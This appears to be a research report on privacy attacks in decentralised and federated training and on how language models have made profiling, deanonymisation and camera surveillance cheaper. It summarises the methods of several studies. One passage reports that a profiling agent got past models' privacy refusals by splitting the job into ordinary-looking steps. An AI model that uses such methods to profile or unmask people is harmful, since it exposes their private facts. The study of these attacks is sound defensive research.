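Under that test, experiments on gradient inversion and membership inference become legal evidence because they show which means of extraction are realistic. A company can cite its use of differential privacy as counter-evidence, but the Board did not say what value of ε would be low enough.

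## Is training without a central server more private?

Removing the central server doesn't by itself make training more private. No single party receives everyone's updates, but each participant now sends its own to other participants, who can analyse them much as a server could. In 2020, Liu and colleagues claimed that such training preserves privacy, but their claim assumes "trusted neighbors" and that nobody beyond those neighbours can learn anything from the models they pass on. Researchers have since shown that both conditions can fail.

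### What a neighbour can calculate

In decentralised gradient descent, every participant keeps its own copy of the model. In each round it averages its copy with its neighbours' copies, takes a training step on its own data and sends the result to its neighbours. For a single weight, the rule is:

w_new = (average of its own and its neighbours' weights) − η × g

As before, η is the step size and g is the gradient.

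Suppose A has only one neighbour, B, and the model has one weight. A's weight is 2 and B's is 4, and they have just exchanged these values. The average is 3. A takes a gradient step from 3 with a step size of 0.1, reaches 2.8, and sends that to B. B knows that A started this step from 3, so A's gradient must be (3 − 2.8) / 0.1 = 2. B now has A's gradient, as a federated server would, and can try gradient inversion to reconstruct A's data.

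Another neighbour hides A's gradient from B, at least for one round. Say A also exchanges models with C, whose weight is 6. A averages 2, 4 and 6 to get 4, takes its step and sends 3.8. If B doesn't know C's weight, it has one equation with two unknowns, C's weight and A's gradient. A gradient of 2 fits if C's weight is 6, but a gradient of 1 also fits if C's weight is 5.7.

This protection disappears if C is also B's neighbour, because B then receives the 6 directly. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) showed that a participant connected to all of a neighbour's neighbours can recover that neighbour's gradient exactly. The attacker doesn't need a map of the network, because a training step changes a model only slightly. It can average different combinations of the models it received and see which average comes closest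 to the neighbour's next model.

B can also take control of A's model. Suppose B wants A's weight to become 10. B can wait until it has seen A's 2 and C's 6, then send 22 instead of its real weight. A then averages 2, 22 and 6 and gets 10. B can use this method to install weights designed to leak data, as a dishonest federated server can. Pasquini and colleagues used it to reconstruct photographs from a batch of 64. They found that an attacker who can't wait for the others' models can use those from the previous round with comparable results.

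### Why researchers rank the two designs differently

Pasquini and colleagues concluded that decentralised training has no privacy advantage over federated learning. A federated participant sees only the average of everyone's updates, whereas a decentralised participant sees each neighbour's model separately. Those models also carry more traces of their owners' data than the federated average does. In a chain of five people, the first person's model takes in the second person's update at half strength, but the fifth person's at only 1/54, because everyone in between has averaged it with other models.

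In tests on several networks, including a 32-member social network, membership inference attacks generally worked better on a neighbour's copy of the model than on a federated model that had overfitted its training data equally. The difference vanished once all the copies had converged. Giving everyone more neighbours reduces each person's influence on their own copy, but it also gives an attacker more models to compare.

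Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*. They assumed that the federated server might be the attacker, and calculated how much an attacker learns on average about each participant's gradient. Without secure aggregation, a federated server receives every gradient, but a participant in decentralised training receives only its neighbours'. In a network of ten people with four neighbours each, each person sees four of the other nine gradients, so by this measure they learn about 44% as much as the server would. With secure aggregation, which reveals only totals, the server learns less than a neighbour does, because its total covers everyone while a neighbour's covers only a few people.

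These results are compatible because the two groups considered different attackers. Removing the server may improve privacy for a hospital that distrusts the company running it, but will probably reduce privacy for one that distrusts the other hospitals, since four of them would receive its update instead of only the server. Ji and colleagues also objected that the membership attack used by Pasquini and colleagues was unreliable, and found that two such attacks gave inconsistent results in their own tests. This weakens the membership results but not the gradient recovery, which is simple arithmetic.

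However, the 44% figure is too reassuring. Its formula counts only the gradients that neighbours send directly, so it leaves out whatever people who aren't neighbours learn.

### Learning about people further away

Over several rounds of messages, a participant can work out the gradient of another participant it never contacts. Suppose that A exchanges models with both B and C, but B and C never contact each other. All three start with a weight of 3, and the step size is again 0.1. B's gradient is 1, A's is 2 and C's is 6, so after one step their weights are 2.9, 2.8 and 2.4. B receives A's weight of 2.8 and works out that A's gradient is 2, because it knows A started from 3.

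A then averages the three weights to get 2.7, takes another step and sends B 2.5. If B assumes A's gradient is still 2, it can add back 0.2 to recover the average, 2.7, and multiply by three to get the total, 8.1. Subtracting A's 2.8 and its own 2.9 leaves C's weight, 2.4. C also started from 3, so its gradient was 6.

B's calculation depends on A's gradient not having changed. If that gradient had risen to 2.3, A would have sent 2.47, and B would have calculated C's gradient as 6.9.

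In *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) turned this idea into a general attack. Every message gives the attacker an equation linking other people's gradients, and the attacker solves the equations together. They tested it on 31 participants in a line, with the attacker at one end. With a simple model and small colour photographs, the attacker recovered informative versions of pictures from participants up to 28 steps away. With a small neural network and handwritten digits, the attacker accurately reconstructed images from up to 26 steps away.

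The tests favoured the attacker in several ways. Each participant held a single picture, the attacker knew the whole network, and the step size was tiny, which kept the gradients nearly constant. El Mrini and colleagues also started the attack on the simple model when training was almost finished, again to keep the gradients nearly constant. They acknowledged that real gradients change, though the attack still worked when the changes were small. The 28-step result therefore shows what is possible rather than what an attacker could expect in a typical network.

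The shape of the network determines much of the risk. In tests on plain averaging, without any training, attackers with more neighbours could generally expose a larger share of the other people (a rank correlation of 0.94). On a network of Facebook friends, attackers mostly exposed people in their own cluster, but sometimes people in other clusters too. For plain averaging, El Mrini and colleagues could calculate who would be exposed before anyone sent a message, so an organiser could check a planned network.

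These results undermine the argument about trusted neighbours. In the example, C trusts A, which follows the rules and never tries to learn anything, yet A passes on enough for B to calculate C's gradient. C would have to trust everyone the messages eventually reach.

Pasquini and colleagues accept that choosing neighbours carefully can help if people can tell who is honest and the software is secure. But in most of the systems they examined, an attacker can connect to anyone. A fixed network is hard to enforce without a central organiser. That organiser could arrange the connections to suit an attack and would be as powerful as the server in federated learning.

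Two features of Liu and colleagues' method make the problem worse. In the version they analysed mathematically, participants average their models several times between training steps. El Mrini and colleagues found that extra averaging makes reconstruction easier, because the gradients stay the same between rounds of averaging. The version that trained best in Liu and colleagues' experiments picks two neighbours at random each time, so over a long run a participant would exchange models with most of the network, whether it trusted them or not.

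### Secure aggregation among neighbours

Participants can use secure aggregation so that each one learns only a weighted total of its neighbours' models. This stops B from subtracting C's model from A's average, but the protection is weaker in decentralised training than in federated learning because each total covers few people. If an attacker controls two participants, one connected to A, C and D and the other only to C and D, subtracting one total from the other can reveal A's model, even when the cryptography is sound.

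*When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to networks where simple subtraction doesn't work. The attackers follow the rules but pool the totals they receive. They don't know other people's models or the weights used in averaging. But every number in a model goes through the same averaging, so a model with a million numbers gives the attackers a million examples of the same hidden weights.

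Cryptographers call this the hidden subset sum problem. It is hard in general, but easier in sparse networks, where each participant has few neighbours. In tests on images, tables and text, Yu and colleagues recovered individual updates and used them to reconstruct training data. The attack requires several participants to collude. It also relies on exact totals, so added noise should make it harder. Two of the researchers, Changlong Ji and Qiongxiu Li, also worked on the 2024 study that ranked decentralised training more favourably.

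If participants are all connected to each other, use secure aggregation and follow the protocol, they would be about as well protected from one another as in federated learning. But each participant then has to communicate as much as a server, which removes the main practical reason for decentralising.

Another option is to change what participants send. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, argue that privacy depends on the training method as well as the shape of the network. Most decentralised systems adapt federated averaging by having participants exchange models with their neighbours instead of a server. Other methods combine training and agreement in one calculation, and participants exchange auxiliary values that pull their models together instead of the models. Li and colleagues think this could improve privacy but found surprisingly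 few studies that had tried it.

### What the proofs assume

Decentralisation can provably improve privacy when participants also add noise. Local differential privacy protects people even if someone reads every message, but Cyffers and Bellet (2020), in *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization*, pointed out that normally no one in a decentralised network sees all the messages. They defined network differential privacy, which limits what each participant can learn from the messages they send or receive.

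In the simplest example, participants in a ring pass around a running total, and each adds a number. Each participant sees the total only when it arrives, already mixed with other people's numbers and noise, so they need to add fresh noise only about once per lap instead of once per person. With 100 participants, this makes the typical error about ten times smaller for the same privacy, which matches what a trusted server could achieve.

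The proof assumes that participants follow the rules, use secure connections and don't collude. If the people on either side of someone share the totals they saw, and the total went from 30 to 34, they know that the person added 4. Spreading the noise across all participants reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Cyffers and Bellet also analysed a version that sends the total to a random person each time. It can tolerate a few colluders, but the privacy gain is smaller.

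Cyffers, Even and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to averaging between neighbours in *Muffliato*. Each participant adds noise to their own value before sharing it, and further averaging mixes in other people's noise, so participants lose less privacy to those farther away in the network. They suggest that this suits medicine, where a patient may trust her family doctor more than other doctors, and other doctors more than the staff of a regional agency.

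The average privacy loss across the network can be close to that of training with a trusted server if information spreads quickly even though each person has few connections. But Cyffers and colleagues warn that this average does not guarantee any individual's privacy. In the worst case, a person is protected only by the noise they add themselves.

Earlier privacy proofs mostly ignored that neighbours' messages repeat much of the same noise. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this repetition and proves stronger guarantees for existing methods. It also introduces a training method that coordinates each participant's noise across rounds, and this method outperformed earlier ones in the paper's tests.

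Koskela and Kulkarni (2025), in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, worked out when ordinary noisy averaging in a decentralised network protects people as well as a trusted server does. They give a condition that can be checked for each pair of person and observer. In simulated random networks of 50 participants, every pair met the condition once there were enough connections. In a large ring, the condition fails for any observer within about a sixth of the ring from the person, so the closest neighbours learn more than they would from a server's average.

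Cyffers and Bellet worked on both the proofs and the attack that reached 28 steps along a line, and they recommended combining decentralised training with defences such as differential privacy. Their proofs don't support the 2020 claim, because Liu and colleagues added no noise to protect privacy.

### Training on strangers' computers

"Decentralised training" also refers to training a large language model over the internet on computers that belong to many people or companies. The purpose is to pool computing power. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) proposed dividing a model into many parts, called experts, and placing them on volunteers' computers, so training could continue when some volunteers disconnected.

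Such runs have since grown. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained on about a trillion tokens of mostly public web text and code. In 2025 it released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that contributors produced by further training an existing open model on mathematics and programming problems. Covenant-72B, from 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of web text.

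The organisers of these runs choose the data, and contributors supply processors. A contributor's update therefore reveals little about the contributor, because even a perfect gradient inversion would recover only text from the shared dataset, not the contributor's own messages or photographs. The people whose web pages are in the dataset gain no privacy from this arrangement.

### Running a model across strangers' computers

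The privacy risk is greater when strangers' computers run a finished model. Petals, a system Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets volunteers run BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. BLOOM is too large for an ordinary computer, so each volunteer's computer holds a few of its layers and passes the intermediate results along.

When someone uses the model, their computer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and sends the lists to a volunteer who holds the model's first layers. The table that assigns a list to each token is part of the published model, so the volunteer can look up each list and read the prompt. If someone asks about the side effects of an HIV drug, the volunteer can see the name of the drug.

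Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the volunteer's computer, like a cloud server, has to process readable data. Computers later in the chain receive numbers that mix information from several tokens, which are harder to reverse but may still reveal the prompt. The developers of Petals warned about this risk and suggested using only trusted machines for sensitive data. A cloud company can read prompts too, but it is identifiable, regulated and bound by a contract, whereas a user of a public volunteer network may not know who is running the first layers.

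## How much cheaper have models made it to watch and profile people?

On-device processing and protected training limit who can see a person's data, but they don't protect data that others already hold, such as camera footage or old forum posts. The labour of going through all that data often protected people.

The US Supreme Court justice Samuel Alito wrote in 2012 that, before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The case, *United States v. Jones*, concerned police who had used a GPS device to track a suspect's car for 28 days. He argued that following a car for four weeks before computers would have taken a large team of agents and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case.

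### Following a car

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what federal agents would spend to track a car secretly by each method available at the time. An agent costs about $50 an hour in pay and benefits. A suspect can spot or lose a single follower, so agents usually place a team around the target. Bankston and Soltani assumed five agents in five cars, which cost $275 an hour, only $25 of it for running the cars. A radio beeper hidden in the suspect's car lets two agents in one car follow from a few miles away, for a little over $105 an hour.

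A GPS device removes nearly all of the labour. Two agents spend an hour fitting it and an hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service charges about $40 a month. The total is about $240 whether the tracking lasts one day or four weeks, so the hourly cost falls the longer the tracking lasts. In some cases, phone companies charged the police even less to locate a customer's phone.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
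|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $275 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 |
| Radio beeper, two agents in one car | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 |

Bankston and Soltani argued that a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that the constitutional limits on police searches should apply, if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it. They compared each technique with the previous generation of technology, which for GPS is the beeper. Over 28 days, the beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as GPS, so GPS easily meets the threshold. Following someone with five cars costs only about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper, so the beeper falls short of it.

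This matches the judges' views. The Supreme Court accepted beeper tracking on public roads in the 1980s, but five justices in *Jones* considered long-term GPS tracking an intrusion. However, Bankston and Soltani built the test around those cases, so the match is weak evidence for it, and they admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. They also anticipated the complaint that the test penalises the police for being efficient, and replied that better policing is welcome but a sudden, radical increase in police power needs new legal limits to balance it.

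### Watching a camera

Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of collecting someone's locations, but left out equipment and the time agents spend reviewing the results. Leaving out review time matters little for GPS, because a computer can sort a list of positions. It matters more for video, which until recently a person had to watch.

Suppose a guard earns $20 an hour and watches ten screens. Each camera then costs $2 an hour to watch, or about $1,460 a month for round-the-clock watching. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, estimates that a large model such as Google's Gemini can analyse video for roughly 10 cents per hour of footage. That is a twentieth of the guard's cost per camera, which would trigger the tenfold test if courts applied it to video.

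Most cameras show nothing of interest most of the time, so companies can save more by analysing only the images captured when something moves. According to *AI costs*, a price note from Video Experts Group, which sells online video services, this typically costs a few dollars a month per camera, depending on how much movement there is. The camera's owner could also run a model on a small computer. If the computer costs $100 and lasts three years, the hardware costs about 0.4 cents an hour.

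| Way of watching one camera | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at $20 an hour with ten screens | $2.00 | $1,460 |
| Large online model, all footage | About $0.10 | About $73 |
| Online model, images with movement only | About $0.004 | About $3 |
| Owner's own $100 computer | About $0.004 | About $3 |

The guard's wage and the price of the computer are round assumptions, but the gaps are so large that different figures wouldn't change the order. The cheaper options are less capable. A service that looks at still images may miss what happens between them, and a small computer is slow. Alerts from Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues' camera took 43 seconds. Electricity would add about 0.2 cents an hour for a computer that draws 10 watts, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

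Checking false alerts can cost more than the analysis. If a camera sends ten a day and the guard spends a minute on each, that comes to about $100 a month. Even with that included, automated watching costs roughly a tenth as much as the guard. An operator who doesn't check the alerts saves the $100, and the people wrongly flagged bear the consequences.

Cheaper models also don't make a new camera network cheap, because analysis is only part of the cost. Fora Soft, a software contractor that writes about video surveillance, estimates that running costs make up about 70% of a camera system's lifetime cost. It says almost every expense, including storage, network capacity, licences and maintenance, grows with the number of cameras.

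But many of the cameras are already installed. The technology news site 404 Media reported on Fusus, whose equipment connects to existing cameras, including those owned by governments, businesses and householders. A memorandum obtained by the site says the product "puts a brain into every camera connected with the system". A town that buys such a product has mostly paid for its cameras already, so analysis makes up much more of the price of the extra surveillance.

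### How much of the saving comes from compression

No study seems to separate how much of the fall in cost came from smaller models, faster chips, cheaper cameras and better networks. But the face detectors that Saha and colleagues published in 2020 show what one piece of research on efficient models contributed.

Saha and colleagues' 225-kilobyte detector needed 0.12 billion multiplications and additions to process an image, about 70 times fewer than the 8.49 billion needed by one of the most accurate detectors of the time. Part of that reduction came from accepting lower accuracy. On the easiest test images the small detector scored 0.80 out of 1 and the large one 0.90, and the gap was wider on the hardest images. A bigger version of the small detector matched the large one on easy and medium images with about a fifth of the computation, but did worse on hard ones. A fivefold reduction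 is therefore a fairer estimate of what the method saved without much loss of accuracy.

Some earlier detectors also needed very little computation. EagleEye used only 0.08 billion operations, but it scored 0.74 on the easy images and needed about five times as much memory. Much of the progress was in making a tiny detector accurate enough to be useful.

If the price of the $100 computer rose in proportion to the computation required, which is only roughly true, a detector that needed five times as much computation would cost about 2 cents an hour to run, and one that needed 70 times as much would cost about 27 cents. Both are far below the guard's $2, so most of the saving over human watching comes from having a model that can recognise people at all, on reasonably cheap chips. Compression matters more for where the analysis can happen. It lets a battery-powered sensor or an ordinary phone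 do the work, and a camera that analyses its own pictures doesn't need a network connection that can carry video all day.

### Working out personal facts from text

Reading people's writing was expensive for the same reason as watching them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) compared human readers with nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. Two people read the profiles and recorded what they could work out about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth. The researchers then gave the same comments to the models.

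The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with the human readers 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. It agreed most often on sex (97.8%) and least often on income (62.5%). In an example written for the paper, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make these turns.

The readers needed 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour, or about $4.30 a profile. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or about 4 cents a profile.

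The accuracy figure measures how often the model agreed with human readers, since the researchers never asked the Reddit users whether the answers were right. The readers could also see which forum each comment came from, and the figure counts only facts they felt at least quite certain about. The researchers chose forums where people tend to reveal such facts, including forums for particular cities, and someone who reveals less would be harder to profile.

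Removing the obvious clues helped only partly. When a commercial tool blanked out places, names, dates and organisations, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The remaining text still included regional slang and references to local habits.

GPT-4 had to be given the comments, but more recent systems find the material themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built one that starts with a person's name and workplace, searches the web, extracts facts from the pages and uses them to choose its next searches. They tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists and asked human experts to research the same people.

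With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system listed about 96 facts per person, and 93% of them were correct. The experts found about 15, all correct. The system cost less than $3 a person and took about 21 minutes, slightly longer than the experts' 18. With GPT-4o, it took five minutes and found about 70 facts, but it refused to profile 30% of the people.

At $20 an hour, an expert's 18 minutes would cost about $6, so the system cut the price of a profile by only a little more than half. But its profiles contained more correct facts, and the cost of each one fell roughly twelvefold, from about 40 cents to at most 3.4 cents. The system also produced six or seven false statements per person, and a reader couldn't identify them without redoing some of the work.

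Computer scientists have unusually many papers and professional pages, so Chen and colleagues ran a second test on 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds, who checked their own profiles and confirmed 92.33% of the facts. The same model, GPT-4.1, had scored only 79% on the scientists, whose profiles the researchers checked, so the result may depend on who checks the facts. Both groups were small.

The facts that upset people most came from combining harmless ones. One volunteer posted about cafés near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. The system used the times and places of these posts to work out the volunteer's weekly travel, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, all of which the volunteer confirmed. Chen and colleagues also told the models to refuse tasks that invade privacy, but this had almost no effect because the system splits the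 job into ordinary-looking steps.

### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Many people write online under a made-up name and rely on nobody taking the trouble to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much effort that now takes. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. A second model with web search then tried to identify the person.

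The system that Lermen and colleagues tested named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6, counting the unsuccessful attempts. The researchers say a human investigator could need hours for the same job, though they didn't time one.

Their second method works on large collections without searching the web. A model summarises every account, and software converts each summary into an embedding, as Apple does with its made-up emails. For each person, the software shortlists the 100 accounts with the most similar embeddings. One model picks the most likely account from the shortlist or rejects them all, and a stronger model checks the choice and assigns it a confidence level. The attacker accepts only matches above a chosen level.

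Lermen and colleagues used this to look for 987 LinkedIn members among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence level set so that 99% of accepted matches were right, the method found 45.1% of the people. An older technique, which had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

The results depend heavily on how much people write. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. At the same 99% level, the method matched only 2.8% of users. At 90%, it matched 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

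The ground truth is better than in the Reddit study by Staab and colleagues, because the Hacker News users had stated who they were. But as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and they probably reveal more in their posts than someone who is. They also tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. The model named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but had no way to be sure.

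### False matches in a large population

In most of these tests, everyone the attacker looked for was there to be found. In real life most accounts have no match on the attacker's list, and each of them is a chance to accuse the wrong person. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of accepted matches that are correct:

precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. Among those accounts, t is the share that the system matches correctly and m is the share that it matches to the wrong person. Among accounts with no match, f is the share that the system links to somebody.

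Suppose a company with 10,000 employees wants to know which of a million anonymous accounts belong to its staff, and 100 of them do. The share of accounts with a match, π, is then 0.0001. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the system could still find about 9% of the matches here with 90% precision. The company would get about ten names, nine of them right.

For that to happen, the system must wrongly link only about one in a million of the other accounts. The test included about 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate. Even if the system made no false links in the test, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate the company would get about 600 false links along with the nine true ones, for a precision of about 1.5%, and hundreds of employees could come under suspicion for things strangers wrote.

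The nine might still be worth finding to someone able to check 600 names. The calculation is also little comfort to a person who is being targeted individually. A stalker who knows that a former partner posts on a certain forum starts with a much higher chance that a match exists, and may need to check only a few accounts.

### What a phone's contents give away

Photographs have become about as cheap to analyse as text. Stanley cites the technologist Simon Willison, who calculated that Gemini could process his library of 68,000 photographs for $1.68. Many apps ask for access to a phone's photographs, and often to its contacts, calendar and location.

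In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) studied what an app could learn from such access. They recruited 465 American adults, paid them $15 each and had them install an app called Priva-See on their own phones. The app collected up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the current location and ten photographs. It chose photographs likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and pictures from folders with names like "private".

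The two models, one for text and one for images, were openly available from Meta and ran on a university's servers. They drafted statements about the person, and a further step picked the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true. This took under three minutes on eight high-end chips. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, the analysis would cost at most about $1.10 a person.

Participants then rated the statements about themselves, calling 48.8% accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and about 31% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. About a quarter of the statements concerned location, 17.4% money and 8.5% medical conditions. One participant confirmed a statement that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and named the drug they took for it. In other cases the models relied on a calendar entry for an ultrasound scan, or on organisation names in a contact list that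 suggested membership of a church.

The errors were often close to the truth. A third of them involved someone's income, which the models tended to guess from the neighbourhood. Others were true of someone else. The system decided that one participant owned or rode a horse, but the person in the photograph was the participant's daughter. So the analysis also covered people who had never installed the app, and almost a quarter of the statements were about "the user or someone close to them".

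Radway and colleagues compare their result with a study in which data brokers guessed people's sex and age group correctly 24.4% of the time. The comparison favours Priva-See, because it could select its own statements while the brokers had to answer a fixed question. Some of Priva-See's statements were also vague enough to fit many people, such as one describing a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. The Priva-See study had no control group that rated statements written about somebody else, so it's hard to tell how much of the 48.8% reflects the phone's data.

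The participants were poorer than the general population, which may have made the income guesses less accurate, and about half of those eligible declined to take part. Radway and colleagues argue that an advertising company with more chips, more data and better models would do better, and this is likely. But their app required at least partial access to every kind of data it asked for, while users of ordinary apps can refuse some of it. After seeing the statements, 52% of participants said they would change which permissions they grant.

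Priva-See sent the raw data to a server. An app could instead run a smaller model on the phone and upload only the five statements. The photographs and the calendar would stay on the device, but the company would still learn about the medication.

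## Does cheaper technology lead to more surveillance, and does published research feed it?

Cheaper technology leads to more surveillance only if cost was holding someone back. Governments and companies also need a reason to watch people, and laws or public opposition may stop them even when the equipment is free. Published research adds to surveillance only if the people who build surveillance systems use it. The largest attempt to trace that use links papers to patents.

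### From papers to patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues studied research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets pictures and video. They collected more than 19,000 papers presented at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published the final version in June 2025.

Six researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line. For each, they recorded the most specific kind of human data that the technology could extract:

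| What the technology extracts data about | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Not specified | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the study's best-known result, that 90% of papers and 86% of patents extract data about humans. The team also looked for technology that would give people full control of their own data, for example by keeping it on a personal server, and found none. Papers rarely describe where data goes, though, so this doesn't show that every design sends data away.

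Many authors included people under the word "objects". One patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". One paper claims to improve the classification of objects and never mentions humans, but tiny lettering in its first figure shows that the classes include "person" and "person sitting". Kalluri told 404 Media that patent lawyers had worked deliberately to establish "object" as a term that covers humans. There is also a technical reason for the usage, since the same program can often find a person or a suitcase. But because of this wording, someone searching the literature for research on watching people will miss much of it.

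Kalluri and colleagues searched the whole collection of patents by computer for 57 words and phrases that they took to indicate surveillance. Of the papers cited by at least one patent, surveillance patents cited 50% of those from the 1990s and 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the two decades.

Most of the fivefold rise comes from growth in the field. Patents cited 664 papers from the 1990s and 2,327 from the 2010s, 3.5 times as many. The share linked to surveillance rose 1.6-fold, which brings the total increase to about 5.5-fold. If that share had stayed at 50%, the number of surveillance-linked papers would still have more than tripled.

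### How broad the count is

The word list is broad. It includes "surveillance" and "license plate", but also "ad", "hand", "street", "friend", "purchase" and "office", and a patent qualifies if any of these words appears once. A patent for a robot arm could qualify by describing a human hand, and many software patents could qualify because they carry a standard copyright notice that mentions the Patent and Trademark Office. Kalluri and colleagues checked ten patents for each word and dropped the words they found unreliable, such as "store", but ten is a small sample. Longer patents are also more likely to contain one of the words by chance, so the share of qualifying patents would rise over time if patents had simply become longer.

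The underlying definition is also broad. Kalluri and colleagues count any gathering of data that someone could connect to a person, which includes a driverless car detecting a pedestrian to avoid hitting them. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, defended this to 404 Media by pointing out that police have asked for footage from such cars. That is a fair warning about stored video, but the pedestrian-detection software would work equally well if the car deleted every frame.

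CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a much narrower definition. It counted English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 on tasks such as face recognition, crowd counting and re-identification (recognising the same person on different cameras). These made up between 5% and 8% of computer vision research, and the share changed little. The most common tasks were general ones that could improve many applications.

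The two results are compatible. Few researchers set out to build surveillance tools, but most work on methods that can find people in pictures. A surveillance company needs both kinds of work, and it can take the general methods from papers written for other purposes.

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found documented ties to military or surveillance work for 44%. About 30% of those with ties did not disclose them publicly. The 44% includes ties anywhere in a sponsor's business, so a conglomerate counts even if its security division is a small part of it. Sponsoring a conference also doesn't show that a company used any particular paper.

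Companies also patent many things they never build, and patents often cite a paper only to explain how the invention differs from earlier work. But a police supplier can use published code without patenting anything, and Kalluri and colleagues would miss that. Their method also treats a paper that makes face detection more efficient the same as one that makes it more accurate. The study is good evidence that computer vision research and surveillance technology are closely connected, but it can't show what the efficiency research contributed.

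### What Chinese police bought after protests

Purchase records come closer to showing actual use. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from firms that make face recognition. It compares these purchases with 9,267 local protests, demands and threats recorded in a database of world news.

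Local police bought more face recognition technology in the three months after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This held after accounting for each area's economic output, population and government revenue, so large budgets don't explain it.

Something else, such as a harsh new local leader, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to rule this out. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether a protest happens, but the weather gives police no other obvious reason to buy face recognition. Unrest that the weather helped to predict was also followed by purchases, with a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38.

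The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying face recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs, as one would expect if software was replacing people on patrol. The purchases seem to have reduced protest. Weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect in areas where the police already had more of this technology, but face recognition bought by organisations such as hospitals and schools made no such difference.

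These results provide little evidence about how much falling prices mattered, because the researchers compared areas within the same three months. That removes the effect of anything that changed across all of China at once, including the price of the technology. The results do show that, at a given price, governments facing protests bought more.

The contracts also helped firms develop new technology. Two years after a firm won its first contract from police in an area with above-average unrest, it had produced about 49% more software products than would otherwise be expected, including products for ordinary businesses. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. Beraja and colleagues suggest that access to government data, such as video from street cameras, helped these firms train better models. Progress in face recognition therefore comes from surveillance itself as well as from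 published research.

### Who buys it abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by the same economists, uses company websites and news reports to identify 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 and the United States in 215.

Allowing for wealth and distance, they found that autocracies and weak democracies were only about half a percentage point less likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from a given country, compared with almost 4 points for other advanced technologies. China sold a disproportionate share of its surveillance AI to these governments, but not of its other advanced technologies. American sales showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest at home, while mature democracies were not.

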